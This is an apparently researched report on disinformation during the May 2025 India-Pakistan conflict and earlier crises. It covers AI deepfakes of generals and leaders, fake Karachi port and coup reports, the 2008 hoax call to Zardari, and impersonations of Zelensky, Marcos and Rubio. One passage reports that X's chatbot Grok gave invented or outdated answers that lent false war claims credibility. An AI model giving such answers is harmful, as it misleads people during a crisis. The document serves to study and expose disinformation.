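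BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) gives the clearest numbers for May 2025. BOOM published 101 fact-checks that month, 69 of them about the conflict. It reports that 64.4% contained old and unrelated material, and 13 were related to AI: seven videos, three images and three deepfakes.

The 64.4% represents 65 of all 101 fact-checks, 32 of which were on unrelated subjects such as elections, cricket and Covid. Even if all 32 involved old material, so did 33 of the 69 fact-checks about the conflict, or just under half. The true share is probably a good deal higher. BOOM does not say how many of its 13 AI items concerned the conflict, but AI items made up at most 19% of the conflict fact-checks (13 of 69).

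In April, before the fighting began, BOOM published 99 fact-checks, 63% of which involved old or unrelated material. That share hardly changed with the war, but the number involving AI roughly doubled from six. Some of the April items were AI versions of a real photograph from Pahalgam, in which a woman sits beside her dying husband, a navy lieutenant. One version added a pool of what looked like blood.

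### The AI fakes of 2025, one by one

The fake admission by General Chaudhry appeared on 8 May, the day after India's first strikes. Khan and colleagues name the journalist Harsh Vardhan Tripathi, the channel Sudarshan News and the Hindu nationalist influencer Chandan Sharma among those who shared it. By 14 May the two most popular copies on X, both from verified accounts, had 824,800 and 365,000 views. Fact-checkers identified the video as fake because it reused older footage and the lip movements didn't match the audio.

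ISD calls the fake admission perhaps the most impactful AI item of the conflict. It got into news reports and concerned the disputed aircraft losses. Its views alone would not justify that assessment, since an AI image of a ruined stadium had more than ten times as many.

The fake video in which Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" if it attacks India was circulating by 1 May, almost a week before India's strikes. ISD does not name the account behind the most popular copy, which had 793,300 views and 13,000 likes. Every identical copy that ISD found carried a "manipulated media" label. Within a day, the most popular copy also carried a correction from Community Notes, X's system for publishing user-written corrections that raters who usually disagree have found helpful. The two leading copies of the Chaudhry video had no such correction. ISD suggests that Trump's fame explains the difference,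 because users and detection software may find it harder to be sure about videos of less well-known people. If that is right, fakes of generals and officials little known outside the region are the most likely to go uncorrected, although what these people say often matters most in a crisis.

The most viewed AI item in these studies was an image that appeared to show the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, in ruins after Indian strikes. An X user named Amitabh Chaudhary posted it, and the post got 9.6 million views, 129,000 likes and 12,700 reposts, according to Khan and colleagues. An account called IPL2025Auction got another million views with a second AI image, which supposedly showed the same stadium hit by a drone. BOOM had identified the first image as AI-generated by mid-May, after the fighting had ended.

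A view count records how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many viewers believed it, how many lived in India or Pakistan, or whether any had influence over the war. Anyone in Rawalpindi could also have checked the stadium in person.

The captured-pilot images came from Pakistan's supporters and targeted India. They claimed that Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh, an Indian fighter pilot, had ejected from her jet and been captured by Pakistani forces. Numerous accounts posted AI-generated pictures and videos of her in custody, which Khan and colleagues describe as the most sustained AI campaign on the Pakistani side. India's Press Information Bureau (PIB) denied the capture. Its *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor* attributes the claim to "pro-Pakistan social media handles", though it gets her first name slightly wrong. A denial like this is weaker evidence than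 tracing the original footage, since a government that had lost a pilot might also deny it.

India's supporters also falsely claimed that a pilot had been captured, using old images rather than AI. BOOM's *Operation Sindoor* traced a photograph of the supposed pilot to the crash of a Turkish F-16 near Diyarbakir in December 2016. A video shared with the same claim, including by a BJP state legislator, also came from Turkey. The Bengaluru clip had served the same purpose in 2019. People have reason to expect pilots to be captured in an air war, and will apparently illustrate such a claim with whatever images are available. AI also let people fake the capture of a particular, famous woman whose face was already known, which they could not do with an old crash photograph of an anonymous man in a flying suit.

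The rest of the AI material mostly showed the other side giving in. A deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, showed him conceding defeat. By 20 May BOOM had also checked AI videos in which Modi, India's foreign minister S. Jaishankar and its home minister Amit Shah apologised to Pakistan. Another video showed Indian soldiers surrendering. An AI-generated page attributed to the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, praised Pakistan's air force.

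Most of these prominent fakes claim that the enemy has lost, which is closer to cheering than to the forged threats in Johnson's scenarios. None shows anyone announcing a coming attack or ordering a launch, though the fake Trump threat comes close.

### Why fact-checks cannot show how common AI fakes were

BOOM's 13% is the share of its fact-checks that involved AI, and the share among all false posts in May 2025 may have been different. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, that readers have sent in, or that editors think could do harm, and they need to be able to prove the answer, so their fact-checks are not a random sample of what is online. Each fact-check also counts once, whether 9 million people saw the picture or only a few thousand did.

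Garimella and Eckles's WhatsApp data show how large the gap can be. Among the most shared images, 7% were falsehoods that someone had already fact-checked, compared with 2.6% in the random sample. The journalists knew of no earlier fact-check for about four in five of the false images in the random sample. Memes with fake quotes and statistics made up 30% of the misinformation in these groups but are almost absent from BOOM's Pulwama list, where old footage dominates. Part of the difference is that the WhatsApp study ran for nine months and the BOOM list covers two days. But old footage is also the easiest kind to disprove, since a reverse image search will often bring up the original.

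The bias could make the AI figures too high or too low. Fact-checkers may pick deepfakes of politicians disproportionately often because they are newsworthy, and may miss very convincing fakes because nobody suspects them. The figures also differ between fact-checkers. BOOM checked 219 AI-generated items in 2025, while Alt News, which works in the same country, checked 39.

Collections that contain only AI fakes can't show how those fakes compare with other kinds of falsehood. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), for example, assembled 112 items that people saw tens of millions of times in total, which gives some idea of their reach.

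Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) uses a better method. Researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts from six large platforms in four European countries during October 2025, on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. For each platform in each country, they drew 500 posts at random, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers judged them. This produces an estimate of how much of what people see is false, and how much of that is AI-generated. There appears to be no such study of India and Pakistan in May 2025, and one would have been difficult to organise in four days.

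### AI's growing share

When a fact-checking organisation counts in roughly the same way over several years, its biases distort the trend less than they distort any single percentage. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) counts 97 AI-related fact-checks in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025, a fifth of that year's total. AI's share in the month of the war was below the 2025 average. Without April and May, AI accounted for about 23% of BOOM's fact-checks that year.

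Some of this growth is unrelated to conflict. Chowdhury classes 78 of the 219 as "slop", low-quality AI filler that people post for clicks, such as a 120-foot snake at a Hindu festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which appeared after the fighting. Twenty-two cases targeted military leaders. Videos showed General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Admiral Dinesh Tripathi, the head of the navy, making false admissions about the conflict. BOOM published only 13 AI fact-checks of any kind in May, so most of this campaign must have come outside the four days when a false admission could have affected the next strike.

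The trend is similar in Britain. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports four fact-checks involving suspected AI in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, though Full Fact has not tried to measure this rigorously.

The best comparison with another war comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, which studied the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a month after the India-Pakistan ceasefire. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) found that AI-generated videos of that war were the most widespread false content of the month, whereas false stories about earlier wars had mostly used pictures taken out of context. EDMO thinks this was because realistic AI video had become cheap and easy to make. It also points to a shortage of real pictures, partly because Israel had asked people not to share images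 of the places Iran had hit.

War with Iran broke out again on 28 February 2026, this time with the United States attacking alongside Israel. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) counted 665 fact-checks about the war in March. The share of fact-checks on all subjects that involved AI-generated content was twice as high as in June 2025.

| Organisation | Period | AI-related fact-checks | Share of all its fact-checks |
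|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury (BOOM) | 2024 | 108 | 8.35% |
| BOOM | April 2025 | 6 of 99 | 6% |
| BOOM | May 2025 | 13 of 101 | 13% |
| Chowdhury (BOOM) | All of 2025 | 219 of 1,067 | 20.5% |
| EDMO | June 2025 | 147 of 1,502 | 10% |
| EDMO | March 2026 | 338 of 1,690 | 20% |

BOOM and EDMO cover different countries and languages, so the figures are best compared within each organisation. The 20% for March 2026 is not the AI share of falsehoods about Iran, which EDMO does not give. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March that the war might already have produced more viral AI images and videos than any previous conflict.

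Larger numbers exist but are harder to interpret. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items in the first week, with over 145 million views. Cyabra sells software that detects such campaigns, so it has a reason to find big ones. Its figure also covers only a pro-Iranian campaign, with no total for other false material to compare it with.

The old methods are still in use. In the first days of the war, Chopra (2026), reporting for the news agency AFP, described recycled images and video-game footage circulating alongside AI-generated combat scenes. When a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, people also shared real footage of him and said it was AI-generated, a newer problem that does not appear in the 2019 lists.

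India and Pakistan have not fought another war since May 2025, but deepfakes continue to circulate. *Altered Videos of Pakistan's Defence Minister Being Shared as Real* (Anika K, September 2026) examines two videos of Khawaja Muhammad Asif, the minister who responded to the invented Israeli threat in 2016. In one, he seems to lament that Pakistan has fallen far behind India and lost its grip on the province of Balochistan. In the original, which an image search found on his Facebook page, he is opening a medical project in the city of Sialkot and talking about a motorway. Voice-detection software flagged the audio as AI-generated, and Pakistan's information ministry had called it fake on 24 August.

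The other video, also an AI-altered fake, looks like a report from ARY News, a Pakistani channel. In it, a reporter asks Asif about the viral clip, and he replies that the words were his and that he stands by them. Anyone who doubted the viral clip and checked the news could have found this false confirmation.

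## How false reports reached newsrooms and ministers

On the morning of 9 May 2025, the port of Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, was working normally, but rumours were spreading that India's navy had destroyed it. Indian television had been reporting its destruction for hours by shortly before noon, when a post on the Karachi Port Trust's official X account also said the port was heavily damaged.

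### Karachi port, 8 to 9 May

At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May (10:30 p.m. in Pakistan), a Hindu nationalist account on X announced that the entire port of Karachi was "in ashes". Another message credited the supposed attack to INS Vikrant, an Indian aircraft carrier, and readers sent it to the fact-checker BOOM. Within minutes, BOOM saw the same claim on news channels.

Karishma Mehrotra of the Washington Post later spoke to more than two dozen Indian journalists and learned how one newsroom came to report the attack. Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan* recounts her article. Just before midnight, a journalist at a major Hindi-language network told colleagues on WhatsApp that the navy "can carry out an attack imminently", citing unnamed sources. Another employee replied "Karachi" and gave no source. Within minutes the channel was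 reporting that the navy had struck the port.

Other channels went further. A Zee News anchor said the Indian navy had demolished Karachi port, and the sound of applause followed, according to Alt News' *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port*. India Today ran a whole segment on the navy's supposed first attack on Karachi since 1971. The anchor on Times Now Navbharat said it would be "a lot of fun" if the navy set fire to the port, according to Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. The channel then showed what it claimed was footage from Karachi.

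ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels had reported the attack, and concluded that they had relied on claims circulating on social media. Some journalists admitted to the Post that they had used posts from influencers close to the ruling party, or from accounts that analyse publicly available images and data. But one said their channel had run the story only after the Indian navy and air force confirmed it. The military did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

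The "in ashes" post took four days to reach 2 million views, so many people may have seen it only after television had taken up the story. People also shared broadcasts on social media. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking group, cites an X user who posted a Zee News clip with the caption "Karachi Port is destroyed". Someone who heard the claim from a stranger on X, a newsreader and a friend on WhatsApp could easily have mistaken one rumour for three independent reports.

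People in Karachi could see that nothing had happened. Middle East Eye's *Social media erupts after Indian media falsely claims destruction* reproduces an X post in which one of them, Naimat Khan, joked that India had destroyed the port without the city noticing. At 8:39 a.m. the port trust posted that the reports were baseless and the port was operating normally, but some Hindi newspapers had already put the supposed attack on their front pages.

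At 11:43 Indian time, the Karachi Port Trust's X account announced "heavy damage" from an Indian strike and said emergency work was under way. Indian outlets shared this as an admission. At 12:40 a new post said the account had been hacked, according to The Week's *Karachi Port Trust X account hacked* (2025). The trust's spokesman, Shariq Amin, told Soch Fact Check the hack happened at around 11:13 Pakistani time, which matches The Week's time for the false post because India is half an hour ahead. A port official told Dawn's *Karachi Port remains operational* (2025) that staff had recovered the trust's accounts within 30 minutes, although the false post and the correction were almost an hour apart.

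In a press release, which appears in The Express Tribune's *X accounts of Economic Affairs Ministry and KPT hacked*, the trust blamed India for the hack and asked journalists to confirm any news with its press office before broadcasting it. According to The Week, the most likely culprits were people sympathetic to India, but neither article identifies the hackers. That evening the trust invited journalists to watch cargo being handled.

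None of these accounts mentions AI-generated material in the Karachi story. The people who spread it used text, old footage and a hijacked account. But AI made the story harder to check. The fact-checker Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that when users asked Grok, X's chatbot, about the port and other supposed Indian victories, it often gave invented or outdated answers that made the false reports look credible.

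### The coup in Pakistan

The second big story of that night began shortly after midnight when, according to the Post, an Indian journalist received a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, India's state-owned public broadcaster. The message said that a coup was under way in Pakistan and that the army chief, General Asim Munir, was under arrest. The journalist immediately posted this on X, others did the same, and major networks broadcast it.

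According to The Express Tribune, Zee News added that an opposition party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, was leading mass protests. Four Indian news sites named General Sahir Shamshad Mirza as Munir's likely successor. Alt News' *Op Sindoor* (2025) links to archived copies of three of their articles, saved between 11:14 and 11:21 that morning, so the story was still online about eleven hours after the reported WhatsApp message. BOOM found nothing to support the story, and a deputy editor at Dawn told BOOM that her newsroom had seen no sign of a coup. Pakistan soon promoted Munir to field marshal.

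Prasar Bharati denies it started the rumour. In a statement published by Storyboard18, an Indian news site, it said it had investigated and found that no such message was sent. It said its news channels had broadcast only verified information during the conflict, and demanded an unconditional apology from the Post. The Post wrote that Prasar Bharati had not responded to its requests for comment, but Prasar Bharati says nobody contacted any of its senior officials.

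The Post's account of the message relies on an unnamed journalist. Prasar Bharati based its denial on an internal investigation, in which official channels would have been easier to check than employees' private phones. An employee may have passed on a rumour without the organisation's knowledge, which would explain both accounts, but this is a guess. Nobody disputes that broadcasters aired the story and that it was false.

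In a nuclear crisis, a false report of a coup could be more dangerous than a false report about a port. Reporters can visit a port, but outsiders have much more difficulty establishing who controls an army. In Pakistan, uncertainty about who controls the army also raises the question of who controls the nuclear weapons.

### Why newsrooms gave way

False reports spread partly because Indian officials said little while the fighting was at its worst. The heaviest strikes came at night, and Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary, generally waited until morning to brief the press. Modi said nothing in public about the conflict until two days after the ceasefire. Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary, told the Post that television filled the gap with "hypernationalism" and created a "parallel reality".

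After the strikes of 7 May, Indian officials held press conferences and showed images of the damage. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, told the Reuters Institute that this seemed to satisfy Indian audiences, who felt less need to invent material, and that the flood of Indian falsehoods came the next day. This is only one editor's impression, but it fits the finding, cited in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), that rumours spread fastest when authoritative information is scarce. India had also blocked the YouTube channels of Dawn and other Pakistani outlets, which made it harder for Indians to follow reporting from Pakistan.

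More briefings might not have been enough, because several outlets disregarded even the Indian government's corrections, according to the Network of Women in Media, an association of Indian journalists. Competition also pushed channels to report quickly. On NDTV, a live microphone caught a reporter complaining to the control room that it kept demanding updates and then asked why he had given it "something fake". Jacob, who used to work in television, said editors once vetted stories before they reached the anchor, but anchors now read out messages from their own phones.

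Channels also filled hours of airtime with retired military officers, who treated the false reports as credible. A retired officer can explain how the navy would attack a port, and viewers may wrongly assume the officer knows that such an attack has happened.

Political pressure made it safer for Indian journalists to report false victories than awkward facts. The Post describes a decade in which the Indian state prosecuted journalists under terrorism, sedition and defamation laws and used tax investigations against critical outlets. Manisha Pande, managing editor of the independent site Newslaundry, said siding with the government was also "a calculated career move" for most of these anchors.

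The Indian government's fact-checkers did little to discourage news outlets from spreading false reports. Alt News reviewed 68 fact-checks about the conflict that the Press Information Bureau posted between 7 and 16 May, and found that only two dealt with media outlets. When the bureau corrected a false quotation attributed to India's foreign minister, it used a screenshot from India Today but blurred the channel's name and logo. It named Al Jazeera, a foreign broadcaster, in two other corrections.

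Some of the falsehoods may have been deliberate. A senior Indian security official told the Post that if lower-level government sources had knowingly spread false claims, they did so to create confusion because "they know the enemy is watching". Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* calls this an admission that misinformation was a deliberate tactic, but the official spoke conditionally. Some partisans were more open. Article 14's *In India-Pakistan conflict, the right wing owns, justifies, tells everyone to spread* describes an X account with nearly 300,000 followers that listed the coup and the attack on Karachi among other untruths and praised the people who had spread them as the "electronic warfare arm of the motherland".

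The same lack of checking led news outlets to report at least one deepfake as real, a fake admission by General Chaudhry. Alt News names Firstpost, NDTV, the Free Press Journal and The Statesman among those outlets. The lack of checking also harmed people in India. On 7 May Pakistani shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a teacher in the Indian town of Poonch, and several channels reported that he was a terrorist commander killed by India. Local police confirmed that he had no links to militants. In June a court ordered police to open a case against News18 and Zee News, and the judge wrote that the apologies some channels had made did not remove the duty to do so.

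### Pakistan's newsrooms

Pakistani outlets also reported victories that had not happened. Alt News found that some presented a clip from the video game Arma 3 as footage of Pakistan's army firing rockets near the Line of Control. The Guardian's *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* describes Pakistani media, journalists and ministers amplifying false claims about a captured Indian pilot, a cyberattack and a coup in India's army. People in each country therefore heard that the other's army was in revolt. Jacob thought the false videos started on the Pakistani side, with X accounts that posted fake scenes of damage in the first hours after India's strikes.

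There is less evidence about how such claims got into Pakistani newsrooms. The Post's reconstruction, the most detailed of its kind, is about India, so the longer list of Indian failures may partly reflect where reporters looked. Pakistani journalists also work under legal pressure. Khan, Khan and colleagues, of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, argue that the disinformation clauses in the country's cybercrime law are increasing censorship.

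News outlets in each country were quick to report the other country's mistakes, but the best corrections often came from a country's own journalists. India's Alt News and BOOM exposed false reports by Indian broadcasters, and Pakistan's Dawn and Geo later corrected the Pakistani foreign minister.

### Ministers who repeated what they had seen

In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter to an invented Israeli nuclear threat. This is the clearest known case of a minister being fooled by a false report. The article was poorly faked, and anyone who read past the headline could have seen that something was wrong. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out that the headline attributed the threat to Israel's defence minister, while the first paragraph attributed it to a former one, Moshe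 Ya'alon.

The Irish Times called Asif's tweet a threat in its headline, *Fake news story prompts Pakistan to issue nuclear threat*, but the tweet could also be read as a reminder that Pakistan could retaliate. Asif later deleted it, according to *Fake news, real consequences* by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. There is no sign that AI was involved.

On 7 May 2025 Asif, who was defence minister again, told CNN that Pakistan had shot down five Indian jets. When the presenter, Becky Anderson, asked for evidence, he replied, "It's all over the social media, on Indian social media", according to the transcript of CNN's *Connect the World* (2025). He added that debris had fallen in Indian-administered Kashmir and that Indian media were covering it. Anderson objected that she had not invited a defence minister on to talk about social media.

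The exchange soon spread online in a distorted form. The X user who had shared the Zee News clip about Karachi quoted Asif as saying that he "saw it on social media". Soch Fact Check rated this misleading because Asif had said where the public could find evidence, not where he had got his own information. That is a fair reading of the transcript, but when asked for proof, Asif offered social media posts and gave no details that would let anyone check the number.

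Asif was directing viewers to a mixture of genuine and false images, in support of a claim that was at least partly true. The Express Tribune's *BBC finds videos showing wreckage of Indian jets downed by Pakistan* reports that BBC Verify authenticated several videos of wreckage and found no earlier copies of a photograph of a tail fin marked "Rafale". Old photographs of other Indian crashes were circulating at the same time. Nothing in the interview indicates that he was relying on an AI fake. However, he said that India had already admitted losing three planes, which the Indian government had not publicly done.

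On 15 May, Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, told the Senate that the Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* confirms that he said this and that the newspaper had published no such article. The supposed front page, dated 10 May, had the wrong price and the misspellings "praized" and "Aur Force". Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* (2025), published the day Dar spoke, reports that the Telegraph said the headline did not appear in its archives.

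AI probably produced the fake Daily Telegraph page praising Pakistan's air force, but nobody has proved it. Geo judged from the garbled text that the page appeared to be AI-generated, and Full Fact said only that it "may have been" made with AI. NDTV's *Pak Minister Cites Fake News To Praise Air Force* reports that India's Press Information Bureau said someone had altered or edited the image with AI. Soch Fact Check's *The Daily Telegraph did not publish article praising Pakistan Air Force* calls the image "heavily tampered with". Pakistan's foreign minister cited the page in a speech despite its many spelling mistakes, perhaps because it praised his own side.

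These examples are all Pakistani, but that does not show that Indian ministers were better at spotting fakes. Modi and his foreign minister said almost nothing in public during the fighting, which left more of the public commentary to television anchors but also gave the two men fewer chances to repeat a false claim.

Ministers can repeat a false claim without anyone giving a military order because of it. Dar spoke five days after the ceasefire, so his speech cannot have affected the fighting. When Asif appeared on CNN, the air battle was already over, and he could ask his own air force what it had shot down. His 2016 tweet is more worrying because it concerned nuclear weapons, but the accounts of that episode describe no change in the readiness of Pakistan's forces.

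## Forgeries aimed at governments

Fact-checkers could debunk the fake Chaudhry admission because it was public. Outsiders cannot correct a forgery that goes straight to a president's telephone or an intelligence analyst's desk, and the officials who receive it may keep it secret for years. Governments can do their own checks by calling the other government back, asking an ally what it knows, or looking at their own radar. The best-documented failure of such checks in South Asia involved an ordinary phone call in 2008, years before deepfakes existed.

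### The call to President Zardari

Late on 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. Zardari's staff would normally have taken a message, consulted the foreign ministry and the diplomats at the high commission, and called back on the number the man gave. They skipped these steps because of the tension over Mumbai and put him through. Zardari tried to be conciliatory, but the caller ignored him and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved immediately against the people behind the attacks. Dawn published the first full account of the call eight days later.

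Zardari had little chance of telling an impostor from Mukherjee by voice. An Indian diplomat told the US embassy in New Delhi that the two men had met informally that May but had never spoken by phone, according to a confidential embassy cable published in Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008).

Many people in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war. By Saturday morning Pakistan's air force was on its highest alert, and fighters carrying live ammunition were patrolling over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. Advisers told the prime minister to hurry back from Lahore. A top security official told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Another official denied that anyone had panicked, but told Dawn that "it was not possible to take any chances". A diplomat who knew about the calls confirmed Dawn's report to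 Reuters, whose story RFE/RL carried. Neither report mentions any change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

Officials in Washington did not yet know who had called Zardari, but they worried that Pakistan might attack to pre-empt an Indian strike. The Stimson Center interviewed many of them for a 2012 study, which quotes a former White House official as saying that the fake call "changed everything". The official was confident that India had made no such threat, and said the American task was to calm the Pakistanis.

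Condoleezza Rice, then US Secretary of State, tried to ask Mukherjee about the threat but could not reach him. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* reproduces passages from her memoir in which she recalls starting to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was about to attack. Pakistan was meanwhile calling the Saudis, the Emiratis and the Chinese. When Mukherjee finally called back, he said he was in his constituency and asked whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were about to launch a war. For a few hours, her failure to reach him had made a false threat seem more credible, even though she was an experienced diplomat with good reason to doubt it.

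India also sent reassurances through other people. On Saturday its foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, told the US ambassador that "no one is mobilising", according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. That afternoon Zardari complained to Karan Thapar, an Indian television presenter who had just interviewed him. Thapar describes what followed in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011). Zardari asked him to advise Mukherjee "not to ring and threaten people". Thapar passed this on at once, and Mukherjee replied that he had made no such call and that a foreign minister should not ring a head of state directly anyway. The next day India's high commissioner in Islamabad asked Thapar to give Zardari a personal assurance that the caller was not Mukherjee. Zardari chuckled, insisted it was no hoax because Pakistan had noted an Indian foreign ministry number, and said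 the matter was closed.

Dawn reports that tensions had begun to ease by late Saturday evening, so Pakistan's leaders calmed down without accepting that the call was fake. They seem to have concluded that India was not about to attack, whoever had made the call. Schelling had hoped that the superpowers could reassure each other in this way.

Conflicting statements from Indian officials made the truth harder to establish. On 1 December Gaitri Kumar, an official in India's foreign ministry, told an American diplomat that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day, and she corrected herself on 3 December without explaining the mistake. The American embassy guessed that she had been misled by talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. On 4 December, five days after Pakistan's armed patrols, the embassy told Washington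 that it now believed the call had not taken place.

The public argument lasted longer. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, said on 6 December that officials had verified the call and that it came from an official number of the Indian ministry. Dawn pointed out that she avoided saying whether the caller was Mukherjee. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, denied the next day that he was the caller. He called it worrying that a neighbouring state "might even consider acting" on a hoax, and accused Pakistan of using the story to distract from the origins of the Mumbai attack.

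### Who made it

Some Pakistani diplomats and intelligence officials blamed someone inside India's foreign ministry because the caller ID showed a Delhi number. India told the Americans that nobody had called from any of the ministry's numbers and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID.

Pakistan may also have misread a genuine call from Mukherjee to its foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, who was visiting India when the attacks began. Kumar told the Americans that Mukherjee read out prepared points and made no threats, and Qureshi said publicly that the conversation had been cordial. The call sounds harsher in later accounts. According to Pakistan Today's *Mumbai attacks*, Mukherjee wrote in his memoir that he told Qureshi to go home. Rice recalls Mukherjee saying that Qureshi had taken his stern words the wrong way, and that he himself had said Pakistan was "leaving us no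 choice but to go to war".

Mukherjee's memoir and *Massacre in Mumbai*, by the former Indian envoy Bisaria, date this conversation to 27 November, but Mukherjee's 2008 statement and the embassy cable put it on the evening of the 28th. The later date is probably right, since the statement and the cable were both produced within ten days of the call and a Pakistani plane collected Qureshi early on the 29th. If so, Pakistan's leaders received a stern message from the real Mukherjee and a threat from an impostor within hours of each other, which would have made the threat much easier to believe. But the genuine call cannot explain why Zardari told Thapar that the caller had spoken to him, or why somebody posing as Mukherjee also tried to reach Rice.

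A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* named a suspect. Unnamed investigators told the newspaper that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom India had freed in 1999 in exchange for hostages on a hijacked airliner. He was then in a Pakistani jail, sentenced to death for murdering the American journalist Daniel Pearl, a conviction that a Pakistani court overturned in 2020. According to the investigators, he used a mobile phone hidden in his cell in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan, and first rang Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari. The Indians started to verify the call and told him that the minister would be in touch. He then rang Zardari pretending to be Mukherjee, and also reached Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani.

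This version explains the Delhi number, which the investigators concluded came from India's own check. If they were right, Indian officials trying to find out whether Zardari had really called them left a genuine ministry number in Pakistan's records, and Pakistan took it as proof that the threat was real. This version might also explain why Mukherjee's office was expecting to hear from Zardari, although the embassy cable gives a different reason.

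There are also good reasons to doubt the story. The army's spokesman said he did not believe that the caller had reached Kayani. *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, an article in the Pakistani magazine Newsline, compared the story to the film *Dr Strangelove* and described a first instinct to dismiss it as fantasy. India's denial that anyone rang from the ministry is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the caller ID. The timing is odder still. The investigators said they reached their conclusion within hours, and that intelligence agencies raided the jail on the morning of 29 November. Yet Zardari was still insisting on the 30th that the call was no hoax, and his information minister vouched for it a week after the raid. Either nobody had told them, or they preferred not to admit the mistake, or the investigators embellished the story afterwards.

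A senior prison official confirmed on the record that staff had found phones and SIM cards on Sheikh. Bisaria accepts that Sheikh was the caller and suggests that boredom may have been part of his motive. The blocked calls to Washington make it very likely that there was an impostor. Sheikh is a plausible candidate, but the public evidence against him is thin.

If the caller was Sheikh, and he wanted the two armies to fight, the call was a prisoner's attempt at catalytic escalation. Dawn could not establish whether he acted alone or with guidance from Lashkar-e-Taiba, whose leaders he knew. If the caller was an Indian official, no third party was involved.

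### Impersonating leaders with AI

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers had broken into a broadcast by the television channel Ukraine 24, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), and the video also appeared on the channel's website. The video was aimed at troops and the public rather than at ministers, but surrender is a military decision that a soldier cut off from his commanders might have to make alone.

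The video failed partly because it was crude, with Zelensky's head sitting badly on a pale, motionless body. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, which researches digital threats, told Fortune (2022) that Zelensky had also been able to reply quickly, and warned that later fakes might be better made. The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* notes that the Ukrainian government had told citizens two weeks earlier to expect Russian deepfakes. Anyone who had heard that warning had a reason to distrust the video before examining it.

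The fake audio of Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos Jr. came closer to the scenarios that worry nuclear analysts, because it appeared to order the use of force against a nuclear power. It circulated in April 2024, during repeated confrontations with China in the South China Sea and just as more than 11,000 American troops were joining the Philippines' annual military exercise. Rappler, a Philippine news site, describes a voice like Marcos's telling the "armed forces and special task groups" to act as they saw fit if China attacked. The audio accompanied a slideshow of photographs of Chinese ships. The South China Morning Post's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China* reports that a YouTube channel with thousands of subscribers released it.

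Some headlines described the deepfake clip of President Marcos as a call for combat with China, but according to Rappler, the order in it applied only if China attacked first. The president's communications office announced on 23 April that no such directive existed. Three days later, it said that a "foreign actor" was probably responsible but did not name a country, according to TIME's *Philippines Says ‘Foreign Actor’ Behind Deepfake of Marcos Urging Combat With China* (2024). The clip, which was posted on YouTube, had little chance of moving ships because Philippine commanders receive their orders through the chain of command. Chinese officials would have been easier to deceive, since they could not ask those commanders what orders they had received, but there is no sign that the clip deceived them.

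In June 2025 an impostor using AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. The account's name looked like Rubio's official email address, and at least two of the officials received voicemails. The State Department told its embassies that the impostor was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts, according to the cable in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. The impostor is not reported to have asked for any military action.

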